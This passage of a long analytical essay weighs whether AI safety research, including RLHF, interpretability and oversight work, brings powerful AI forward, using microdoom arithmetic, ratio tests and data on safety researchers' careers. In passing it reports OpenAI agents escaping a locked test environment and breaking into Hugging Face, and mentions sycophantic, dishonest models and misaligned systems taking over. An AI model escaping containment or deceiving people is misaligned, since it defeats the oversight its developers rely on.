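Christiano has always believed that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. He gives the example of John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and, in Christiano's view, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Habryka found this example unconvincing because Schulman had safety motives and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed a commercial bottleneck. A team that developed RLHF with no connection to Christiano would be better evidence, but the only other capabilities lab Habryka knew of that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined after leaving OpenAI.

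*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a direct reply to Christiano from the safety company Conjecture, argues that nobody can assume someone else would have done the same work, because few researchers were working at the cutting edge of machine learning and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning step by step. For a few years, hardly anyone knew of the technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-based game. Once it became widely known, AI companies began training their models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable.

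Conjecture also argues, less convincingly, that even a small advance made slightly early can have large consequences because progress is exponential for much of its course. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 5%. The absolute gain in capabilities keeps growing, but every later milestone arrives only 26 days earlier, regardless of when the discovery was made. If someone else would have made the same discovery two years later, the lead disappears at that point. In this simple model, a replaceable discovery has a lasting effect only if it speeds up growth in the meantime, for example because a better product earns money that pays for more research. The argument therefore depends, like Habryka's, on successful products leading to more investment.

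The company's last point is that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. This is true, and the sum can be large. If each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount brought powerful AI forward by one day and the effects were additive, the total would be about three years. Nobody could detect a one-day shift, so a researcher who sees no sign of having sped up AI development has learned little about the total.

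The chance that someone else would have done the work reduces the researcher's benefit as well as the harm. Another commenter on Christiano's essay said that if others would have done RLHF anyway, his work on it must have been neutral overall. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He is right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm, since his work may also have made AI products useful sooner.

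The timing of safety research can still make its benefit outweigh its harm. Suppose safety researchers develop a method in 2019 that companies would have developed for themselves in 2023, when it became worth money to them. The researchers get four extra years to study it, and if no company earns anything from it before 2023, the early start causes no spillover through products. Christiano takes a similar view, saying that his team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially and that others would have done it when it mattered. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT, which made RLHF commercially important while hardly anyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic had it ready. If having to build RLHF from scratch would have delayed a comparable product by even a few months, the early research did some harm.

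The benefit of starting early also turned out smaller than Christiano had hoped. He wanted to move on to more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a human judges the result. He had expected these to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. He considers this the strongest argument against the value of his work, since researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on something that worked with small models. RLHF did still give researchers real failures to examine.

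### Spillover from other kinds of safety research

RLHF may be an unusual case, but the forum post *Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten AI timelines. One of its examples is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Developers who better understand what they are building can build it faster. This mechanism is plausible, but there is little data on how often safety advances shorten timelines.

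Tracing how often capabilities papers build on safety papers would provide data on how much safety research speeds up AI development, but no citation study appears to have done this. The closest is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024), which covers interpretability research in language processing. It draws on a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, a survey of 138 researchers and hand annotations of 556 papers. It found that other researchers often cite interpretability work and build on its findings. However, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) points out that most of those citations do not credit the work with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. The work mainly influences how researchers think about models, which might still speed up their research, but this effect is very hard to measure. Much of this interpretability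 work also had nothing to do with safety.

Another bibliometric study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), covers 6,442 papers but measures how little safety and ethics researchers work together, so it can't settle the question either.

Documented cases are easier to find, at least for interpretability. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 papers that use interpretability to change models, with whole sections on making models more capable and cheaper to train. In one case, researchers identified the components most important for mathematical reasoning and trained only those. In another, researchers trained a single steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, and matched the reasoning performance of models fully trained with reinforcement learning. Others found the neurons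 that respond to particular languages and achieved significant gains by updating less than 1% of the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes early successes in using a model's internal attention patterns to design rewards for reinforcement learning, but turning such findings into better training algorithms remains an open problem in general.

A survey that collects successes can't show how common they are. Orgad and colleagues, who would like to see more practical uses, say that successful cases make up a relatively small fraction of the interpretability literature. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and ordinary fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Where that holds, developers could get the same benefits more easily without interpretability, so the counterfactual spillover is close to zero.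 One exception is in robot learning, where researchers traced which training demonstrations were hurting performance, removed them, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Orgad and colleagues also hope that interpretability will narrow the search for better model architectures and save labour and computing power. They count this as an advantage, but an estimate of net risk should count it as a harm.

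When safety research is less useful, its benefit shrinks along with its harm. Many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is largely untested. Weak evidence that interpretability speeds up AI development is therefore not enough to reassure an interpretability researcher, because the estimate of how much risk their work reduces, before subtracting the harm, may also be too high.

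Oversight research, which develops ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge, has a closer connection to capabilities. RLHF began as a step towards it. A newer method, presented in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), combines oversight with interpretability. It trains small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity and uses their output as a reward in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in its own account of the work, also titled *Features as Rewards*, that this succeeded without unwanted side effects and that the probes could still monitor the model afterwards. Reducing hallucinations makes a model safer in some uses and easier to sell in nearly all of them, so the same result counts towards both the benefit and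 the spillover.

Some of the monitoring methods that Zhang and colleagues review work in a similar way. One tracks the model's uncertainty while it reasons and has it redo a step when the uncertainty is high, which makes long chains of reasoning significantly more reliable. Christiano wrote in 2023 that better feedback and greater robustness would keep making AI systems more useful, and that people could raise the same objections to research on them as to RLHF.

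The evidence in these cases covers fewer steps than the evidence for RLHF. It shows that a method improved a model in an experiment, but not that a leading developer adopted it, earned more money and built powerful AI sooner as a result. Those later steps may have happened without public evidence, since companies keep many details of their training secret. But anyone who estimates how much interpretability or oversight work shifts timelines is guessing at most of the steps.

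There is no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of even the first link for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. But benchmarks in general help developers by giving them a target and showing which methods work. A safety test that measures how well a model carries out long, difficult tasks could do the same.

The available data on evaluations measure how much safety research depends on AI capabilities, not how much it advances them. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) used a language model to score 477 safety papers and posts by how much their main results depended on advanced AI systems. Only 2.7% needed a frontier system. Evaluations and benchmarks relied on advanced systems more than any other subfield, and in 62.5% of them stronger models had helped without being essential. Evaluators therefore often work with models that developers are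 still trying to improve, so their findings may be useful to those developers. To find out how often the findings help, someone would need to score capabilities advances by how much they relied on safety research.

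## What a day of acceleration costs in microdooms

To weigh a timeline shift against a benefit in microdooms, someone has to decide what a day is worth. The value of delay is the fall in existential risk from powerful AI arriving a given time later. Multiplying it by the shift gives the harm:

harm = timeline shift × value of delay.

If a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, each day of delay lowers it by 10,000 / 365, or about 27 microdooms. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Three days of acceleration would add about 82 microdooms, more than the 49 that a whole career averts in Jurkovic's logarithmic model.

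The one-percentage-point shift is only an illustration, and the table also shows shifts a tenth as large and ten times as large. The last two columns give the shift at which the harm cancels the benefit. The figure of 0.36 microdooms per researcher-year comes from the 2026 calculator, assuming a 25% probability of catastrophe.

| Fall in risk from a year's delay | Cost of one day | Cost of three days | Shift that cancels a 49-microdoom career | Shift that cancels a 0.36-microdoom researcher-year |
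|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2.7 | 8.2 | 18 days | 3.2 hours |
| 1 point | 27 | 82 | 1.8 days | 19 minutes |
| 10 points | 274 | 822 | 4.3 hours | 2 minutes |

Someone who finds all three rows equally believable should use their average rather than the middle value. The average is 3.7 points a year, or about 101 microdooms a day, because the highest value dominates. The multiplication works only for short shifts. At ten points a year, two years of delay would remove all of a 20% risk, so the value of each further year must eventually fall.

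### What people say a year is worth

Published estimates of the value of delay are scarce. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend the time on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He does not quantify the reduction, but if two years would halve a 20% risk, each year would lower the risk by five percentage points and each day by about 137 microdooms.

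A day lost to spillover is probably worth less than that. Amodei is describing a coordinated slowdown in which developers use the extra time well, which is very different from an ordinary day of AI development. He also sees drawbacks to delay. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less optimistic about what a year or two can do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Both views could be right, because the first two years could halve the risk and reducing the rest could take much longer. A critic of an earlier Amodei essay guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would be about 20% if Anthropic led its rivals by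 three months, and substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well. If "substantially lower" means 10%, each extra year of lead reduces the risk by roughly four to six percentage points.

These guesses all fall between one and ten percentage points a year, though turning them into numbers required further guesses. They come from people who think the risk is high. At the calculator's default risk of 0.75%, two years that eliminated the risk entirely would be worth less than 0.4 percentage points each.

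Anthropic's actions are more modest than the essay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland projects that observing this pause throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. If a year of delay reduces risk by one percentage point, those delays would reduce it by about 380 and 770 microdooms, respectively. If a year reduces risk by only a tenth of a point, the figures are 38 and 77, which is still comparable to the effect of a researcher's whole career in the logarithmic model.

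### Deriving the value from the field's own output

Choosing the value of delay separately from the gross figure may make the two inconsistent. Delay is valuable partly because it gives safety researchers more time to work, so an estimate of what a researcher achieves in a year also implies something about the value of a year's delay.

On the 2026 calculator's assumptions about returns to effort, another year of work by 1,100 average researchers would reduce a 25% risk by

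25% × 5% × log₂(1 + 1,100/15,000) ≈ 0.13 percentage points.

That is 3.5 microdooms a day, close to the top row of the table. The figure would be higher if the extra time also let governments pass laws or the public debate what it wants from AI, and lower if delay had downsides.

If safety research were the only thing that made time valuable, the break-even amount of acceleration would hardly depend on how effective the research is. A field of 1,100 people loses 1,100 days of work for each day of acceleration, so an average researcher-year breaks even when it brings powerful AI forward by 1/1,100 of a year, or about eight hours. Better research makes both the researcher's contribution and the lost time more valuable, so the eight hours don't change. With 3,000 people in the field, the break-even point is just under three hours.

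For today's field of 1,100, losing Christiano's three days amounts to about nine researcher-years, so his four years of work only had to be 2.3 times as valuable as an average researcher's to make up for the loss. That is easy to believe of someone who led a research team at OpenAI. In Jurkovic's Pareto model, the top tenth of researchers produce nine times the mean value on average. But if the field had 10,000 people when it lost those three days, the loss would be 82 researcher-years, and his work would have to be about 20 times as valuable as the average.

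### Which days disappear

Christiano replies that he doesn't think bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did major harm, because people did so little work to reduce AI risk in a week of 2018. He adds that an earlier awakening may even have been good.

Whether he is right depends on what makes the safety field grow. If people join because they see impressive AI systems, faster progress in 2018 brings forward both the danger and the response, so the world loses three days like those of 2018, when few people were working on the problem. If the field grows over time regardless of AI progress, the world loses the last three days before the danger arrives, when thousands of people may be working with much more informative models.

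Both are probably true to some extent. ChatGPT presumably attracted many people to AI safety. But it takes years to train experienced researchers, pass legislation, negotiate international agreements and develop technology for verifying how much computing power each country uses. If people become concerned about AI earlier, some of this work starts sooner, but it doesn't go any faster.

Amodei also thinks the value of delay has changed. He says slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

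On this view, the most valuable time is between the first models worth studying and the first critically dangerous ones. A breakthrough that brings both forward by a week leaves this interval the same length, but a permanent increase in the rate of progress shortens it. If the interval would have lasted two years, 1% faster progress shortens it by about seven days. The extra investment that followed ChatGPT may therefore have done more harm than RLHF did as a one-off technical advance, even if both brought powerful AI forward by the same number of days.

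### Overhangs

Christiano also objects that much of any delay would not last. If developers avoid a useful technique, people underestimate AI for longer, and progress becomes faster and more abrupt once they find out. He calls this an overhang. Spending works similarly. If training the first transformative system costs $1 billion instead of $10 billion, companies can still raise their spending tenfold very quickly afterwards, so Christiano would prefer that it cost $10 billion. He also expects most useful safety work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous, which makes abrupt progress at that stage especially bad. He concludes that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF.

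The conversion can account for the fraction of the shift that later events undo. If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, a three-day acceleration adds fewer than 49 microdooms when a little over 40% of it is undone, and 16 when 80% is undone. If progress catches up abruptly enough after an early delay, the delay could even increase risk, and an acceleration would then reduce it.

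But companies can catch up only as fast as physical limits allow, and they can't build chip factories as quickly as they can increase their budgets. How much of a delay remains should therefore depend on which resource was limiting progress. Lifland projects that delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate, so about 94% of the delay would disappear. By contrast, he projects that the 14-day waiting period would delay the automation of AI research by about 14 days, because it applies again to every new frontier model.

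If the same holds in reverse, a safety technique that saves a developer six weeks on one training run may bring powerful AI forward by only a few days. Speeding up the use of AI in AI research would matter far more.

### The ratio test

Another approach compares progress on safety with progress on capabilities, without estimating how much risk a day of acceleration adds. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, use the term "relative progress problem" for the danger that alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards. Useful products can bring in money and help with AI research. Safety findings can inspire capabilities researchers, who may also win grants meant for safety. Warnings about powerful AI can make people want to build it. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on enabling models to handle longer texts, whose authors wrote that the work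 would not have been possible without inspiration from interpretability. Like Christiano, Guest and colleagues suspect that such incidental insights matter little overall.

They want society to keep the ratio of safeguards progress to capabilities progress high. An earlier model proposed an exact threshold. Gooen and Shovelain (2015), in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, suppose that a certain amount of research remains before anyone can build a general AI, and another amount before anyone can build a safe one. Let S be the remaining safety work and C the remaining capabilities work. A result that contributes s units of safety and c units of capabilities (c is no longer the side harm, as it was in the earlier formula) helps only if

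s/S > c/C.

In other words, a result has to complete a larger fraction of the safety work than of the capabilities work. In their example, 2,000 units of safety work and 200 units of capabilities work remain. A result that contributes 6 units of safety and 1 of capabilities completes 0.3% of the first and 0.5% of the second, so it fails even though it contributes six times as much to safety. It leaves 1,994 units of safety work and 199 of capabilities work, a slightly worse ratio than the original 10 to 1. A result that contributes 14 units of safety and 1 of capabilities passes.

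Passing the test doesn't mean that safety will be ready in time. Suppose other researchers add 20 units of capabilities a year, so that general AI is ten years away. To finish the safety work first, a group must do 200 units of it a year, even if it contributes nothing to capabilities. If it manages 250, it can let 5 units of capabilities research reach others each year, or 1 for every 50 units of safety, whereas the test would have allowed 1 for every 10.

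### When the test gives the wrong answer

Gooen and Shovelain assume that AI will be safe if the safety work is finished first and unsafe otherwise. A commenter on their post called this probably the most controversial assumption, because the model isn't very useful if people have a long time to make a general AI safe as it develops. If unfinished safety work also reduces risk, the pace of research matters more than how much work remains.

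Suppose the safety field produces only 50 units a year, while capabilities research still produces 20. The result that failed the test brings general AI forward by 1/20 of a year, about 18 days. The safety field would have produced 2.5 units in that time, but the result contributes 6, so 3.5 more units of safety work are done when general AI arrives. The result fails the ratio test only because the test compares it with all 2,000 units, most of which nobody will finish in time. If the field produced 200 units a year, it would be on course to finish exactly when general AI arrived, and the ratio test and this pace-based comparison would give the same answer. The eight-hour limit for an average researcher-year uses the pace-based comparison.

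Another weakness is that nobody knows how to measure a unit of safety research or how many units remain. Guest and colleagues avoid the need for a threshold by ranking projects by the ratio of how much they reduce large-scale risk to how much they increase usefulness. They advise governments and foundations to start with the highest ratios and move down the list as their budgets grow. Their examples of projects with high ratios include making AI honest and detecting anomalous behaviour, but their reviewers sometimes disagreed with the choices. They also mention the objection that a good ratio matters less now if more capable systems will make safety research easier later, although it will still matter at some later point.

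The forum post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* applies the idea to RLHF. It argues against classifying a technique as either safety or capabilities, because most techniques are partly both. It says RLHF has a poor ratio because it helps a lot with the alignment needed to sell products and much less with preventing a superintelligent system from killing everyone. It also says that people who join an AI company to work on alignment tend to look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to justify to their acquaintances. This is a reason to distrust researchers' own estimates when they come out slightly above the threshold.

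A single ratio also leaves out what a result makes possible later. Charlie Steiner, in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, compares research to a technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery unlocks others. Some branches lead to safe superintelligence and others to dangerous superintelligence, and the players have different goals, such as profit, knowledge or speed. Whether a discovery helps depends on which branches it opens and who is ready to follow them. Steiner worries less about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that unlocks an entirely new capability. Under the ratio test, that discovery would count as a small c even if it removed the last obstacle to something dangerous.

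Steiner also doubts that a safety researcher's contribution to capabilities is negligible next to the work of hundreds of thousands of AI workers. A major machine-learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, and few of them addressed the kind of robustness that superintelligent AI would need. He guesses that a safety researcher in such an area has only about ten effective competitors.

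### Accelerating capabilities on purpose

Some recent proposals would fail a simple ratio test by design. The safety researchers Greenblatt and Stastny want AI systems to be able to do all safety research sooner, relative to the arrival of more dangerous capabilities, and they accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. Wei Dai suggests making AI systems better at strategy, so that they might realise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He warns that misaligned systems could use the same skill to take over.

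These proposals can make sense because they change the pace of safety research, which Gooen and Shovelain hold constant. Suppose a project brings automated safety research forward by 60 days and dangerous AI forward by 20. The field loses 60 days of ordinary work and gains 40 days of automated work. If automation makes research ten times as fast, those 40 days equal 400 ordinary days, for a net gain of 340. If it makes research twice as fast, the net gain is 20 days. If people can't trust the results enough for automation to help, the project loses 20 days.

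A critic of such proposals doubts both inputs. Current systems can be sycophantic and dishonest, so a lack of trust may limit automated safety research more than a lack of ability does. The abilities that safety research needs are also useful for AI research in general, because both require reasoning well about questions with no clear right answer. Chain-of-thought prompting looked harmless too, but it led to today's reasoning models. If dangerous AI arrived 55 days earlier instead of 20, the project would gain only 5 days of automated work, and automation would have to make safety research more than 12 times as fast to make up for the 60 days lost.

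Supporters could answer that companies already spend so much on capabilities that a small safety project can't add much. The critic finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that these same capabilities are neglected and easy to improve.

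## Careers, new companies and the race between developers

A safety researcher can bring powerful AI forward by changing jobs, even if their papers do not speed up its development. Some people move from safety into capabilities research, and a few have founded or joined companies that build the most advanced systems. Students, investors and governments also learn from warnings about AI how much the technology could be worth.

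For a career move, the expected harm is

harm = probability of the move × years in the new job × acceleration per capabilities researcher-year × value of delay.

The probability has to be the change in a person's chance of doing capabilities work that results from entering safety. This change can be negative. If a safety fellowship lowers someone's chance of a capabilities career from 20% to 4%, it has slowed capabilities research.

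### Where trained safety researchers end up

The most detailed public figures come from the training programme MATS. Its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers a 2024 survey of people from its first four cohorts. Of the 72 respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (containing AI systems that may be misaligned), 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied too late to be included. Counting them gives 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thinks this would be misleading because other late replies are still missing.

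More than half of the alumni never answered, and people who have left the field have less reason to. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni. If a tenth of those who didn't answer went into capabilities, the true share was about 6%. Other counts are similar or higher. Someone who reviewed the profiles of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, but warned that the sorting was quick and partly subjective. A MATS insider, commenting on a March 2026 post called *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, said that in the programme's long-run career data, eight alumni have safety jobs for every one in capabilities, which puts 11% of the two groups combined in capabilities.

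These percentages leave out people on developers' safety teams, who generally described their work to MATS as alignment or control. They may still help their employer recruit or make its products easier to sell. Most participants in a 2024 extension of the programme wanted to join a leading AI company, but the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding by that December. Employment figures from that period therefore understate how many would have joined a developer if offered a job.

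Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, suggests that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) points out that the median participant is already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. Some safety researchers were heading for other fields. Neel Nanda, now a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a trading firm's offer before spending a year on safety internships.

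The capacity-building post also gives evidence that such programmes change careers. Its author funds them at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 60% named a programme or organisation that the author's team funded among their four biggest influences. The funder ran the survey, so respondents may have had its grantees in mind. Anyone who uses these answers to credit programmes with new safety researchers should also count against them the alumni they steered into capabilities work.

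Some people have left a safety organisation to speed up AI on purpose. Epoch AI studies trends in AI progress, and the capacity-building post lists it among organisations doing safety work. In April 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced that he would lead a new company, Mechanize (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). His two co-founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, also came from Epoch. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents learn office work, starting with software development. Besiroglu wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible" (quoted from the New York Times in Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, 2025). The move and its purpose are documented, but it's less clear how much of it to attribute to Epoch. Years of measuring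 AI progress presumably gave the three founders expertise and contacts, but people with their views might have started such a company anyway.

### The price of a career move

One commenter on the capacity-building post made up a round figure of 10,000 capabilities researchers for illustration. If they alone drove progress, a year of work by an average researcher would bring powerful AI forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, or 53 minutes. If a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, bringing AI forward by 53 minutes raises the risk by one microdoom.

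The table shows the expected harm, in microdooms, from a safety trainee who might move to capabilities work for ten years. It treats the whole probability of moving as counterfactual.

| Probability of the move | A year's delay is worth 0.1 points | 1 point | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.014 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 4.1% | 0.041 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 11% | 0.11 | 1.1 | 11 |

For comparison, ten years of average safety work avert about 12 microdooms on the 2026 calculator's assumptions, with a 25% probability of catastrophe and no discount for replaceability. Only the figure in the bottom right cell is large enough to nearly cancel that benefit.

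The 53 minutes are an average, and part of the progress comes from chips and electricity, so the marginal figure is probably lower. But if 1,000 people at the leading companies do most of the work that matters, each of them accounts for nearly nine hours of progress a year, and every figure in the table is ten times too low for someone who joins them. This is a real possibility for MATS alumni, since two of the three capabilities workers in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* were on pretraining at Anthropic, one of those companies.

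Kidd uses an exchange rate instead. He thinks one more median MATS participant in safety is worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, because much capabilities work is pointless and safety has more easy problems left. The MATS insider who gave the ratio of eight to one now puts the exchange rate closer to 100, though he doesn't think 10 is crazy.

The earlier arithmetic provides a check on these rates. If extra time is valuable only for safety research, a year's delay is worth a year's work by the whole safety field. In a year, 10,000 capabilities researchers then cancel out the work of 1,100 safety researchers, so each safety researcher offsets about nine of them. That supports Kidd's original range. A rate of 100 would require a much larger capabilities workforce, or one whose median member does far less than the average. The rate falls if extra time is also valuable for passing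 laws and reaching agreements. If a year's delay is worth a full percentage point, a safety researcher offsets only 1.2 average capabilities researchers.

### What the founders said

Critics of the safety movement often accuse it of helping to start three of the leading developers: DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders' statements support part of this accusation.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. People close to the movement recall that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, their first big investor. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded, had interested many people in artificial general intelligence, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling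 a critic, so the last claim should probably carry less weight. An email he sent to Elon Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, is better evidence. In it, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Court filings later made the email public.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several had done safety research there. Anthropic's 2023 statement of its views on AI safety says they started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and weren't confident it would go well.

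People worried about AI founded all three companies and gave that worry as one of their reasons. That much is documented, and the rest is inference. Founders also want scientific glory and money, and nobody can test whether Hassabis would have found another investor in 2010 without the safety movement. The founders' statements also don't show by how many days the companies shortened the timeline.

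Safety research also had little to do with the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, which grew out of conversations, essays and introductions more than technical results. Anthropic is the exception, since its founders had learned to build large language models partly through safety work. Someone choosing between writing a paper and running a recruitment campaign should therefore not assign both the same share of responsibility for the founding of these companies.

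### Who should carry the cost of a founding

Company foundings are so rare, and their effects so large, that the average harm per person depends mostly on how many people it is divided among. Suppose, for illustration, that the three companies together brought powerful AI forward by a year, and that this added one percentage point of risk. The harm would be 10,000 microdooms. Suppose also that there were 100 safety researchers at the time, compared with the 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers Kidd estimates are in the field today.

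| Who carries the cost | Calculation | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 researchers of the time | 10,000 / 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 people in today's field | 10,000 / 3,000 | 3.3 |
| The next hire, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a founding that saves developers 30 days | 822 / 1,000 | 0.8 |
| The next hire, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one that saves them 10 days | 274 / 10,000 | 0.03 |

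The figure in the first row is twice the gross figure for a whole career in Jurkovic's logarithmic model, and anyone who accepts it may well conclude that the early field did net harm. It is a mistake to count the second row when choosing a career, because someone who graduates in 2026 can't have caused anything in 2015. Only the last two rows matter for the next hire.

The future figure is probably far lower than the historical one. The capacity-building post argues that so much outside money and interest now goes into AI that a safety programme can't accelerate it much. One more developer among a dozen well-funded ones changes less than the first did. But the chance is not zero. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has since started another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

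If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the founding term is larger than the 0.41 microdooms for an ordinary career move in the middle of the earlier table. Surveys can't rule out that rate, because a sample of 72 alumni would have only a 7% chance of including even one such case.

An estimate that counts the historical harms should also count the historical benefits. One commenter on the capacity-building post thought that if the founding of the three companies counts as a result of such work, the work has probably been strongly net negative. Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits as broadly, including a long public record of taking the problem seriously before others did. He still finds it quite plausible that the total is negative. The post's author disagrees, and suspects that without the movement the world would now face the same dangers with less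 understanding of them and little extra time. I found no numbers on either side, and they disagree as much about how far the movement shifted timelines as about its value.

### A closer race at the same speed

New companies can raise the risk even if they don't make powerful AI arrive any sooner. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by pressing on whatever its rivals do, so they all press on. A company with a long lead can spend some months on testing and stay ahead, but with one more competitor close behind, it is more likely to lose its lead during those months.

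A new company can add a lot of risk by shortening a careful developer's lead. The guess about Anthropic's lead, given in the discussion of delay, implied that each extra year of lead lowers the risk by four to six percentage points. Losing one month of that lead would therefore add 3,300 to 5,000 microdooms, the same as speeding up AI by four to six months if each year of acceleration adds one percentage point. By the same calculation, a careful new company lowers the risk if it takes the lead from a reckless developer. Safety-minded founders naturally expect their companies to do this, but not all of them can be right.

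Arguments addressed to governments can have a similar effect. An adviser who wants officials to take AI seriously may tell them that AI could decide the balance of power between states, and officials may respond by funding it. Safety-minded people use this argument. Willison (2026) notes that Amodei, in Anthropic's position on openly released models, warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States. The warning may be sound, but it also describes a race that the United States has to win. I would estimate a low counterfactual effect for any one researcher here, since generals and chip companies make the same case and have better access to officials.

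### Staff who hold the race back

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that had 1,324 signatures by early August. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary, so the signatories did not ask for a slowdown now. According to SmarterX, they include Amodei, Legg, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so some of the people accused of starting the race are also asking for a way to slow it.

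OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI says that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that the company hopes to contribute to work on the tools under US government leadership, according to the text the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This commits OpenAI to very little, because it leaves open when that point comes and who decides.

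Even a small effect on policy could matter, however. Suppose the statement raises the chance of a coordinated one-year slowdown by one percentage point, and that such a slowdown would lower the risk by five percentage points, as in the earlier reading of Amodei's essay. The statement would then avert 500 microdooms, or 0.38 per signatory. An average capabilities researcher, at one microdoom a year, would add that much risk in four and a half months. The balance is better for signatories whose names carried more weight, but their work also tends to speed up AI the most.

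There is also some evidence that developers show restraint in practice. Altman said that OpenAI had to pause its own training after its agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He later said that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. The break-in was reason enough to pause, so the pause is weak evidence that safety-minded staff would have obtained one without it.

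### Evidence that would separate the two effects

A programme could measure its effect on career moves by following everyone who applied. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers from ranked lists. It could compare applicants just above the cut with those just below it and count how many in each group end up in capabilities work. Kidd has discussed going further and choosing among applicants at random. Either design would measure the difference in probability used in the formula, which MATS can't get from its 2025 alumni survey because the 123 respondents were volunteers. But reliably telling a 4% rate from a 2% rate would take about 1,100 people in each group, or nine cohorts of the present size.

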